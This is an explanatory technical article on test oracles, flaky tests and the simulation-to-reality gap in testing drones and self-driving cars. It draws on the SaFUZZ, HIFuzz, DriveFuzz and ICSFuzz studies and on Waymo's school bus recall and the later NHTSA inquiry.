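Suppose a remote pilot switches a simulated drone to Position mode halfway through its mission. The drone should brake and hover. If it flies on to every remaining waypoint and lands on time, it has ignored the pilot and failed the test. An oracle that checks only for a completed mission would record a pass, and it can get the other results wrong as well:

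| Simulated flight | Result if the oracle checks only for a completed mission | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot requests Position mode; drone ignores the request and finishes the mission | Pass | Fail |
| Pilot requests Position mode; drone stops and hovers | Fail | Pass |
| Drone finishes the mission before the program sends the request | Pass | Invalid |

In the SaFUZZ paper, Chambers and colleagues criticise oracles that rely on mission completion, and they cite their own HIFuzz as an example.

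A better oracle needs a correct response for every command in every state, and sometimes nobody has chosen one. In one SaFUZZ test, the drone ignored a Return command during takeoff. The requirements didn't cover this case, so the team had to decide on the correct response, and they chose landing.

### How HIFuzz narrowed 700 runs to 29

In HIFuzz's first stage, a program replaced the human pilot and sent the flight controller the messages that a hand controller's sticks and switches normally produce. Chambers and colleagues ran 700 simulated tests this way. They labelled a run "abnormal" if the drone flew too high or for too long, landed too fast, or did not finish the mission and disarm its motors.

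They also compared each flight with the log of an ideal one. For every position b in the ideal log, the program found the nearest position p in the test flight. It then kept the largest of these distances:

deviation = max over b of (min over p of ‖b − p‖)

This measure can show that the drone missed part of its route, but not that it flew somewhere else as well. If a drone completed the route and then flew 500 metres away, the deviation would be close to zero, because every point on the ideal route would still have a test position near it. A long unplanned hover on the route wouldn't increase the deviation either. HIFuzz recorded the maximum altitude and flight time separately, so it could still catch some of these flights. Also measuring the distance from each test position to the ideal route would catch more. A large deviation isn't always a fault, because a drone that obeys its pilot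 may have to leave the route.

The team then sorted the runs into nine clusters, a number chosen with the elbow method. From each cluster with an abnormal run, they took the abnormal run nearest the centre. They also checked the runs near the cluster edges for unusual cases. This took about an hour and produced 29 tests for people to fly in the simulator. Four reviewers at first disagreed about 12 of those flights and eventually judged 19 of the 29 problematic, so the automatic labels were only a rough guide.

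### SaFUZZ's decision tree

The SaFUZZ team wrote its oracle as a decision tree, a series of checks that ends in a pass, a failure or an invalid test. For a pilot who requests Position mode during a mission, a simplified version would be:

1. Did the drone reach the required state and flight mode? If not, the test is invalid.
2. Was it still in that state when the command arrived? If not, the test is invalid.
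3. Did the flight controller change to Position mode? If not, the test failed.
4. Did the drone leave its mission and hover? If not, the test failed. Otherwise it passed.

The team took about six hours to build the full tree and another hour or two to correct it. They drew on PX4's documentation and their own experience, so a team without a flight-software expert would probably need longer. The same tree works for every test from a specification, so six hours is little time when spread over thousands of runs.

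One of the mistakes corrected in the tree involved Hold mode. When a pilot requests Hold on a multi-rotor drone, PX4 reports Position mode instead, because the drone behaves similarly in both. The tree checked for Hold, so it recorded a failure.

### From failing runs to a cause

SaFUZZ next clusters the failing runs. It picks the runs nearest to and farthest from each cluster's centre and does more tests around each, with different conditions and delays. It records the results in a truth table, where each row lists a combination of conditions and whether it led to a failure.

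The takeoff tests described earlier show why these extra runs are useful. The pilot's request for Position mode always failed in the first second and never after five seconds. In between, it failed in 65% of runs, which could easily pass for random variation in the simulator. But the drone normally begins its takeoff in Stabilized mode and then changes to Offboard. When the team sorted the runs by the flight mode at the moment of the request, the pattern became much clearer:

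| Flight mode when the request arrived | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Stabilized | 100% |
| Offboard | 0% |

The delay mattered only because it determined which mode the drone was in. If the delays in the middle band were evenly spread and the mode always changed at the same moment, the change came after about 1 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.6 seconds. The team had not known that the software ignored pilots during this period.

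SaFUZZ then searches the table for the smallest sets of conditions that lead to the failure, called minimal cut sets. In this example, the failure occurs when the drone is taking off in Stabilized mode and the pilot requests Position mode. It does not occur without the request or once the drone is in Offboard mode. The program draws each set as a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its conditions below.

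A fault tree can contain only conditions that the tester recorded. If the team had logged the delay but not the flight mode, the analysis would have stopped at 65%. The tree also can't show the effect of a condition that stayed the same in every run. For instance, all the tests of pilots' mode changes took place in calm air, so they can't show whether wind makes this fault worse.

### What SaFUZZ found

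The full campaign produced 77 failing runs:

| What the tests covered | Tests | Failing runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' mode changes | 3,600 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Failsafe actions | 6,480 | 56 | 0.9% |
| Geofence responses combined with pilots' commands | 1,080 | 11 | 1.0% |
| Total | 11,160 | 77 | 0.7% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how serious a fault is. If the 3,600 tests were spread evenly, about 180 of them combined takeoff with a request for Position mode. If they had all failed, as the short-delay reruns did, the first row would show far more than ten failures. The count is probably low because the specification pairs takeoff with Offboard mode, in which the request works. The main campaign seems to have hit the fault only occasionally, and the reruns revealed how consistent it was.

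The 77 runs came down to 11 failure cases. The lead software architect of Drone Response examined each fault tree and the flight logs in two meetings with a researcher. They confirmed eight:

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Land command while hovering | The software ignored it |
| Request for Position mode during takeoff | The software ignored it |
| Switch to Offboard mode while landing | The drone alternated between the two modes and flew jerkily towards an old target |
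| Request for Position mode while flying home after a geofence breach | The software did not respond until the drone had landed |
| Return command during takeoff | The software ignored it |
| Poor satellite signal | The drone alternated between landing and taking off |
| Request for Position mode after a geofence breach that triggered only a warning | The software ignored it |
| Landing in Stabilized mode | PX4 did not disarm the motors |

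Eight of the 11 cases were faults, seven in how the drone changes modes or states and one in PX4 itself. The other three were oracle errors, all caused by the way PX4 reports Position mode. The oracle was therefore correct in 73% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because two of the six faults that the team later tried on a real drone did not occur there.

To find out whether ordinary development would have caught these faults, the team froze a copy of the software in January 2024 and ran SaFUZZ on it in July 2025 (misprinted once in the paper as July 2024). Meanwhile, the developers kept working on the main version without seeing the results. A program searched their 889 commits for the names of flight modes and application states and found 147 matches. The researchers read these and found four that fixed real errors in mode or state changes. They also found two relevant issues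 in the issue tracker, but one concerned a state that did not exist in the frozen version.

The developers had found only one of these faults themselves, the ignored Land command, which they fixed in July 2024. They had missed the others despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. SaFUZZ took 248 hours of computing, but it used all of them to look for this kind of fault, while the developers were also building and testing everything else.

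Chambers and colleagues argue that the missed faults matter because they could make a search-and-rescue drone land unexpectedly, fly away or get stuck in the air. That seems right, but a dangerous fault can still be rare in normal use. For example, pilots probably don't often request Position mode in the first four seconds of a takeoff. The commit search may also have missed repairs whose descriptions didn't mention a mode or state, and some faults could have disappeared when developers rewrote the code for other reasons. Running the failing tests on the July 2025 version would have shown which faults remained.

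The evidence is also narrow. The researchers tested only one system, which their own group had built. A colleague of theirs confirmed the faults, and they did not compare SaFUZZ with a random baseline. The results are good evidence that SaFUZZ found real problems in Drone Response, but much weaker evidence that another team would find as many.

### Oracles for self-driving cars

Oracles for cars can rely more on general rules, because every car should avoid collisions and obey traffic law whatever its mission. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) lists eleven rules from the public benchmark for the CARLA simulator. Three cover collisions with fixed objects, pedestrians and other vehicles. The rest cover red lights, stop signs, leaving the lane, driving much too slowly, failing to yield to emergency vehicles,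 blocking traffic, leaving the route and running out of time.

DriveFuzz, by Kim and colleagues, uses a shorter list of checks. The fuzzer reads a virtual collision sensor on the test car and compares the car's speed and position with the simulator's record of speed limits, lanes and traffic lights. About 76% of the bugs it found caused a collision in at least one test, and 60% caused a traffic violation.

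Some bugs make a vehicle stop and never move again. Autoware stopped at the bottom of a steep hill because its laser scanner detected the road levelling out ahead and the software treated the road as an obstacle. CARLA's built-in driving program treated stop signs as red lights and waited forever for them to turn green. DriveFuzz caught both bugs with its 60-second limit on standing still.

Traffic rules need exceptions. A car that crosses a yellow line to get around a blocked lane may be driving sensibly, but it would violate a strict lane rule. Kim and colleagues let testers adjust the rules and save the camera images and sensor data from each violation so that a person can check doubtful cases.

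They also tested the oracles by planting errors. For example, they disabled the detection of traffic lights to make the car run red lights, and forced the steering left to make it leave its lane. They ran 100 scenarios for each of five kinds of error. The oracles missed only four cases, all lane departures that CARLA's sensor had failed to register.

### Who caused the collision

A collision sensor registers contact regardless of who caused it. In a simulation of the Scottsdale crash, it would record a failure even though the Waymo car was waiting at a red light.

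DriveFuzz limits other road users' speed, keeps their starting positions at least a few metres apart, and prevents pedestrians from standing at the kerb and jumping out at the last moment. But some of its simulated drivers head straight for their destination without watching for traffic, so they can hit the test car from the side or from behind.

Kim and colleagues count these rear-end crashes as bugs in the driving software because it detected the approaching vehicle but didn't try to avoid it. Its planner considered only objects ahead. This is a strict standard, since most people wouldn't blame a driver for being hit from behind. It also affects the results, because two of the three bugs behind the failures in the trials comparing DriveFuzz with and without its driving score were of this kind.

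A tester who wants to assign fault can check whether the car broke a traffic rule and whether it could have stopped once the danger was visible:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead of a test car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 30 mph the car needs nearly 20 metres to stop, so it can't avoid the pedestrian by braking. From 20 mph it needs about 10 metres and stops in time. A tester who considered only braking would excuse the software at 30 mph, but a careful driver might have slowed down beside the parked cars. The tester can record such a crash separately from both clear faults and crashes like the one in Scottsdale.

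Once testers decide that the software was at fault, they still have to find which part of it failed. DriveFuzz records the messages between the car's modules, so a tester can replay a crash and check in order what the sensors measured, how the perception software interpreted it, which path the planner chose and what commands the control software sent. Two modules contributed to the narrow-range fault described earlier, where Autoware hit a stationary obstacle while turning, so testing either one alone could easily have missed it. The perception software measured the distance to the obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planner didn't account for the car's size either, so the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle.

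A replay can also show that the driving software was not at fault. In one crash, the car drifted out of a left turn and hit a building. The messages showed that Autoware had commanded increasingly sharp left steering, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly.

### Collisions that the simulator misses

*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the collision sensor in CARLA 0.9.13 could miss some crashes. In one example, the corner of a car hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked it over, but the simulator reported no collision. CARLA's sensor caught all 100 planted crashes in the DriveFuzz check, but those were direct hits by a fast vehicle.

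The fuzzer ICSFuzz uses a second check in addition to the collision sensor. It draws a three-dimensional box around each road user and calculates how much the boxes overlap. If the overlap exceeds a set threshold and the sensor has reported nothing, ICSFuzz records a missed collision. It starts from scenes that are certain to end in a crash, then makes a series of small changes to the car's speed, its angle and the distance at which it turns or speeds up.

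Fu and colleagues ran several versions for 36 hours each:

| Method | Missed collisions found |
|---|---|
| ICSFuzz | 473 |
| ICSFuzz starting from scenes without a crash | 148 |
| ICSFuzz with random changes | 65 |
| DriveFuzz with the same box check | 12 |

The 473 cases fell into ten types, of which DriveFuzz found only three. Many were glancing blows, but in one type the car hit a bicycle squarely from behind and sent it flying. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases and quickly fixed some. One received an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws.

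The DriveFuzz results are a better guide to how common missed collisions are in ordinary testing than those from ICSFuzz, which deliberately searches for them. For the three types found, missed collisions made up between 1% and 3% of the DriveFuzz tests, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 0.03%. Even a small share matters because a guided fuzzer may discard a real crash as a near miss.

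The box check is easy to add to an oracle, but it can raise false alarms because a box around a bicycle and its rider contains a lot of empty space. The tester should therefore watch a replay of any run in which the box check and the sensor disagree.

### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same software and scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues repeated 220 short routes in CARLA, each with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. The result changed between runs for 43.6% of the routes, compared with just over 31% in their earlier study. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that changed most.

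MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was far more consistent, with three flaky tests out of 1,000. (The paper's description of the set-up mentions 1,500 scenarios.) But the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and used a different driving program, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

The share of tests found to be flaky also depends on how many times the tester runs each one. A test that fails one time in ten has an 82% chance of giving the same result in two runs, but only a 35% chance in ten runs.

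CARLA's results vary between runs partly because it uses a game engine, which does many calculations at once and doesn't guarantee their order. The driving software can also add variation. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the planning module in Apollo always produces the same path from the same input. But in a live simulation, messages from the other modules arrive at slightly different times, so the planner's input changes from run to run. In one scenario, Apollo cut in front of another car and hit it in 4 of 20 runs, and safely stayed behind it in the other 16. Of 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, 187 revealed collisions but gave different results when repeated.

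Some software is random by design. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes an elevator controller that searches for good assignments partly at random, so it can send a different elevator each time, even in a repeatable simulator.

Reproducing a flaky failure can take hours. If a crash happens in 4 of 20 runs, a tester needs 14 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Those runs would take about three hours at 13 minutes each, the approximate average for the CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). To save time, Huai and colleagues record the messages from the original run, reconstruct the planner's input and run the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions every time and cut the time needed by 44% to 78%. It works only for the planning module,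 so a perception fault would still need the full simulation.

Another option is to run each test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats results as more reliable when both simulators agree. The driving software has to work in both, which can be a serious obstacle. Osikowicz and colleagues used different driving programs in CARLA and MetaDrive because adapting one program to run in both would have required major changes.

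Many researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed between 1% and 5% of its tests as flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Drone simulations also vary between runs, as *SensoDat* (2024) points out, but discarding every drone test with mixed results would be a mistake. Doing so would have removed the middle delay band of the SaFUZZ takeoff tests, where a real fault caused the 65% failure rate.

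When a test fails on only some runs, it is better to repeat it, log the flight mode and application state at the moment of each command, and check whether the failing runs have something in common. A tester should be equally careful with a test that always passes, because after 20 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

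## Confirming simulated failures with human pilots and real flights

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality a false alarm. False alarms waste developers' time, but a simulator can also miss a failure that does happen in reality, and the resulting false confidence can leave a dangerous fault in a vehicle that people use.

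Real flights can expose both errors, but fuzzing a real drone is slow and can destroy it. In *Truth or Dare*, a 2023 conference talk, Cleland-Huang warned that effective fuzz tests will inevitably make some drones crash or fly away. She also worked on HIFuzz. After its automated runs, people fly a few selected tests in the simulator, and the team then does a safety review before testing in the field.

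### Real pilots in the simulator

In the human stage, the drone is still simulated, but a real pilot flies it with the kind of hand controller used in the field. The pilot can't see most of the drone's internal states, so a phone app prompts the pilot to take actions such as switching to Stabilized mode. After the flight, the app asks how well the pilot understood what the drone was doing.

Two researchers flew the 29 tests that Chambers and colleagues had picked from the clusters of automated runs. One set up and started each test, and the other acted as the remote pilot. Four reviewers then judged the flights.

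| | Problematic | Acceptable | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| After discussion | 19 | 10 | 0 |

If the reviewers kept the 17 verdicts they had first agreed on, they ended up judging ten of the 12 disputed flights problematic.

Three tests of the kill switch, which should cut the motors, show why some flights were hard to judge. In one, the drone landed immediately, as the team wanted. In another, it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the pilot and the onboard software gave conflicting commands until the drone crashed. The reviewers marked the second flight as problematic too, although it ended safely, because the drone didn't do what the pilot expected. A pilot who uses the kill switch because the drone is heading towards someone needs it to come down immediately.

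The struggle for control revealed a fault the team had not known about. The onboard software could fail to detect that a human had intervened, so it kept flying its own mission. Chambers and colleagues compare this with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The cause in those crashes was different, because the airliners' software was using an incorrect value for the aircraft's angle. The tests also showed that pilots could select Offboard mode from the hand controller, after which the drone would not respond to the controller's commands.

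The simulated flight that climbed to 377 metres after a switch to Stabilized mode also came from this stage. The drone was already rising when the pilot switched modes, and it travelled more than 550 metres before the other researcher ordered it to land. Chambers and colleagues attribute the climb to the drone's trajectory and momentum. The throttle was probably also a little high, or the simulator had too little air resistance, because air resistance should gradually stop the climb of a drone whose motors only balance its weight. The team proposed moving the Stabilized switch to a less prominent position and adding a monitor to detect such uncontrolled flight.

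The human stage was less realistic than the team had intended because of limitations in the software linking the hand controller's radio signals to the simulated PX4, so some of the 19 problems might not occur on a real drone. The researchers plan to add a physical flight controller to the simulation or replace this stage with one built around such a controller.

### The safety review and the redesigned takeoff

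Before a test can move from the simulator to the field, HIFuzz requires a safety review:

1. The team analyses what could go wrong, for example with a fault tree.
2. It fixes the problem or reduces the risk.
3. It repeats the test with a human pilot in the simulator to show that the change works.
4. It prepares any instructions that people need to fly the test safely, and only then flies it.

The throttle problem shows how talking to pilots can change a fix. Sticks in the wrong position contributed to problems in five of the 29 flights, two of which involved the throttle. Automated runs could show that a wrong throttle position was dangerous, but not why trained pilots kept leaving the stick there. The pilots' feedback suggested that they did so because of the stress of supervising several drones during takeoff.

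The team reprogrammed the takeoff so that the drone could leave the ground with the throttle already in neutral. Pilots no longer had to move it there, whereas a reminder would have left busy pilots with the same task. The team also designed an alert for when the throttle is out of neutral after takeoff.

Two tests had entered the safety review when Chambers and colleagues published the study in 2024, but the team had flown only one. That flight confirmed that the redesigned takeoff worked. The other fixes had not yet been developed.

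HIFuzz repairs problems before the field stage, so its flights can't show how many simulated failures would have happened on a real drone. SaFUZZ tested this by flying software that still contained the faults.

### SaFUZZ's faults on a real drone

For the field check, Chambers and colleagues used a six-rotor drone with the same frozen software and PX4 version as in the simulations, and changed only the mission coordinates. A computer operator watched the drone's state on a screen and told the pilot when to change the mode with the hand controller. The team flew tests for six of the eight confirmed faults.

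| Situation | What the real drone did | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Land command while hovering | Started to land, then went on to the next waypoint | Yes |
| Request for Position mode during takeoff | Ignored the pilot and took off | Yes |
| Switch to Offboard mode while landing | Alternated between modes and nearly crashed | Yes |
| Return command during takeoff | Ignored the command | Yes |
| Request for Position mode while returning after a geofence breach | Behaved correctly | No |
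| Request for Position mode after a geofence warning | Responded immediately | No |

Real flights reproduced four of the six simulated faults, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If the six were a random sample of simulated faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share that real flights would reproduce is about 22% to 96%.

The near crash was more serious than the jerky flight in simulation, and the pilot had to take over to save the drone. A tester should therefore prepare for a worse outcome than in the simulation, especially when flying software with a known fault.

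Both misses involved geofences, which suggests that the simulator represents them poorly. The real drone's geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered earlier than expected, which supports this explanation. Simulated responses to a breach in the HIFuzz geofence scenario may therefore also differ from those of a real drone.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. In the simulation of the fifth situation, the program requested Position mode immediately after the geofence response began. In the field, the operator had to notice the change and tell the pilot, who then moved a switch. The researchers designed one field test per fault and didn't report repeated flights, so they could have missed an intermittent fault. A tester could check the effect of timing by measuring the delay in the flight log and repeating the simulated test with that delay. If the simulated drone then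 obeyed the pilot, the geofence model might not be the cause of the difference.

The team left out two faults. One required a poor satellite signal, and nobody could easily control the satellites' positions during a real flight. The other occurred when the drone landed in Stabilized mode, which could have caused a crash.

All six field tests came from simulated failures, so the comparison could reveal false alarms but was poorly suited to finding tests that pass in simulation and fail in real flight. To find those, a team also has to fly some tests that passed in simulation.

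### A takeoff fault that simulation never showed

The HIFuzz team had already encountered such a failure, a takeoff fault that affected about one in seven real takeoffs. Chambers and colleagues note that some failures may occur only in the real world, especially race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. They describe the takeoff fault only as random, so a race condition is possible but unconfirmed.

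The formula used earlier for random testing also gives the number of takeoffs needed to see this fault. Each takeoff has a 6/7 chance of going normally, so for n takeoffs:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (6/7)ⁿ

Setting this to at least 95% gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(6/7) = 19.4

The team therefore needs 20 takeoffs.

| Real takeoffs | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
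| 7 | 66% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 19 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 95.4% |

Seven takeoffs are not enough, even though the fault appears once in seven on average. The number needed also depends on the estimated rate. The team would need 29 takeoffs if the fault really appeared once in ten, and 14 if it appeared once in five.

The calculation assumes that the result of one takeoff doesn't affect the next. If the fault occurred only when the electronics were cold, for example, 20 takeoffs in quick succession might include only one chance to see it. Spreading the takeoffs over several days and restarting the drone between them would make the test more useful.

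Twenty short takeoffs are manageable, but testing for a fault that appears once in 100 flights would take 299. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can replace some of these flights, because they use the real circuit board without risking a physical crash. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends following them with flights in an indoor arena or another controlled space before moving to the open field. Outdoor tests are still necessary. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) lists drift in satellite positioning and misaligned sensors among the problems difficult to reproduce in simulation alone.

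### Hardware, tracks and road logs for cars

Car companies also move between simulation and real vehicles. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described a series of tests that gradually replaces simulated parts with real ones. Besides hardware-in-the-loop tests, the series includes vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a real car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. Tests on closed tracks and public roads add real sensors and road conditions.

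Each step can expose different faults. One interviewee said software simulation may be good enough to test some functions but can't reveal hardware failures or delays. Another described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions, much like the drone's takeoff fault. The interviewees had no effective general solution.

Track time is often too short for repeated tests. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports lessons from a project that compared simulated and track tests of a Volvo XC90. Sensor failures left gaps in the data, and the real and simulated recordings used different time steps. The team also had too few runs per scenario to draw statistically significant conclusions. Participants recommended a full rehearsal, including data processing, and spare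 track days.

Replaying road logs tests the software without a track by feeding it sensor data that a car has already recorded. The recorded scene doesn't change when the new software steers or brakes differently, so replay can't show what would happen next. Some simulators therefore reconstruct the scene and generate new camera views when the car leaves its original path.

*Sim2Val* (2025) used such a simulator to pair real drives with reconstructions of them, 138 at intersections and 75 on curves. Real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9 for two measures of driving. Combining them reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 82.9%, equivalent to having nearly six times as many real drives. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the values agree. A simulator that always placed other cars one metre too far away could have a perfect correlation and still show near misses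 as safe passes.

### Agreement between simulation and a real track

To find out whether a simulated failure is real, a tester has to compare the outcomes of matching simulated and real tests. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) made this comparison for two driving programs, using a small car on indoor tracks. One program used a camera and a neural network, and the other used a depth sensor and separate perception, planning and control modules. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

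The researchers compared real runs with pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop tests and mixed reality. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved but its program received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Program and scene | Real track | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
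|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

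Pure simulation matched the real failure count in only three of the six rows, and in all three the real car never failed. In the other rows, it produced false alarms once and false confidence twice. Mixed reality matched every count. Matching counts alone can be misleading, so the researchers also compared the cars' paths. In the hard scene with the depth sensor, the mixed-reality collisions happened where the real ones did, but the vehicle-in-the-loop collision involved a different obstacle.

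The researchers then gave the second program the true positions of the obstacles in the hard scene, and the real car completed all eight runs. The car's earlier failures had therefore come from perception errors that had not shown up in the simulation.

Because the tests used a small car and few runs, their failure rates are a poor guide to full-size cars on public roads. But the results show that adding a real vehicle isn't enough if its sensor data remain unrealistic. For a perception fault, a tester may learn more from mixed reality than from putting a real car in a fully simulated scene.

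Differences in speed can also distort a comparison. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a real vehicle reached 5.6 metres per second and its simulated counterpart reached 12.8, so the researchers had to adjust the turning rates for speed before comparing them. The simulated body also barely rolled under sharp sideways acceleration, probably because its suspension was too stiff. A tester who finds a mismatch like this can correct the simulator before using it to judge more failures.

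Regulators also need such comparisons. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), several United Nations vehicle regulations accept virtual tests as evidence for approval only if physical tests at the same facility support the results. Yet of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported pass/fail rates or how often the driving software disengaged. The reviewers call for matched real and simulated tests that report how many passed in both, failed in both, failed only in simulation and failed only in reality.

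## Checking a fix and deciding when to stop

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Waymo had fixed the way its cars behave around school buses. Waymo had installed a software fix almost a year earlier and filed it as a recall. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars had slowed or stopped for these buses and then driven past them.

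### The school bus recall

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between old and new software. An older feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The August 20, 2025, release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

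In the first known case, on September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10. By then it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction update. Tests based on past incidents need to run on every release, because a team that reruns its school bus tests only after changing its school bus code could miss such a fault.

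The Austin school district had documented 19 further violations by November 24, according to an NHTSA email to Waymo, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Five happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet.

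The new investigation, called a recall query, covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

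Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. Citations undercount incidents, since the first known case in 2025 didn't lead to a citation. Most incidents could also have come after the fix even if it helped a lot, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 60 in the 50 weeks after it. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2 a week, or by 73%. School holidays and changes in fleet size would distort that comparison, so the best measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove past.

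At least one later incident happened differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this incident, which took place in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

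The agency has not yet determined the probable cause, and one case doesn't show what happened in the others. But replaying the September incident on the new software could have revealed this problem only if the test included a remote assistant who gave the wrong answer. In its recall report, Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't describe the tests, so outsiders can't tell what they covered.

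### Variants that keep the cause

To check a repair, a tester should rerun the original test and then change its details while keeping the conditions that caused the failure. For the recalled Waymo fault, the variants could look like this:

| Keep in every variant | Change between variants |
|---|---|
| A school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm | Direction of approach, number of lanes, length of the stop |
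| A test car that has stopped or is stopping | Its distance from the bus and its position in the lane |
| Something that could make the software conclude it is blocking a priority vehicle | The bus itself, a city bus behind, a fire engine at a junction |

Only someone with access to the software's internal messages can check whether the last condition in the left-hand column occurred. An outside tester would see only whether the car waited.

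Each variant should run on both the old and the new software, because a pass on the new version is little evidence that the fix worked if the old version would have passed too.

| Old version | New version | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The repair works in this variant |
| Fails | Fails | The repair is incomplete |
| Passes | Fails | The update has broken something |
| Passes | Passes | Nothing about this repair |

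Researchers have begun to automate such comparisons. CoCoMagic, one of the tools reviewed in *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), searches for realistic scenes in which two versions of a driving system differ most in how they break a set of rules. Practitioners at a carmaker thought it could support their regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything.

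A repair can also overcorrect. Waymo's fix stops the car from putting the priority vehicle ahead of waiting for the school bus. A tester would want to check whether the repaired car still makes room for an ambulance when there is no school bus, and what it does when both are present.

SaFUZZ found that Drone Response ignored requests for both Position mode and Return during takeoff. If developers fixed only the response to Position, a replay of the Position test would pass even though the drone still ignored Return. Variants of the test should therefore keep the takeoff but change the pilot's command, as well as the wind, the route and the delay.

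### Generating variants with Bug2Scenario

Someone has to decide which details caused a failure, and *Bug2Scenario*, published in November 2026, gives part of this work to a language model. It starts from failures that the fuzzer DriveFuzz has already found in Autoware. The model reads the scene, the type of failure and a summary of the moments before it, then proposes an explanation. The system stores this as a cause pattern with four parts:

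- the road users, objects or signals involved
- how they interacted, for example a vehicle partly blocking the test car's route
- the type of failure, such as a collision
- the conditions that every variant must keep

The model then suggests changes to the traffic, route or weather in general terms, and a program with fixed rules writes the simulator file. The program rejects proposals with missing or unsupported values instead of letting the model fill them in. Before the simulation, further checks look for problems such as a vehicle placed off the road or a route that no longer passes through the critical area.

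After the simulation, people compare the video and recorded data with the cause pattern, because the same scene can fail for another reason. In one example, the car originally hit a road user in its path. Given only the information that the failure was a collision, the model produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. With the cause pattern, it produced another collision of the original kind.

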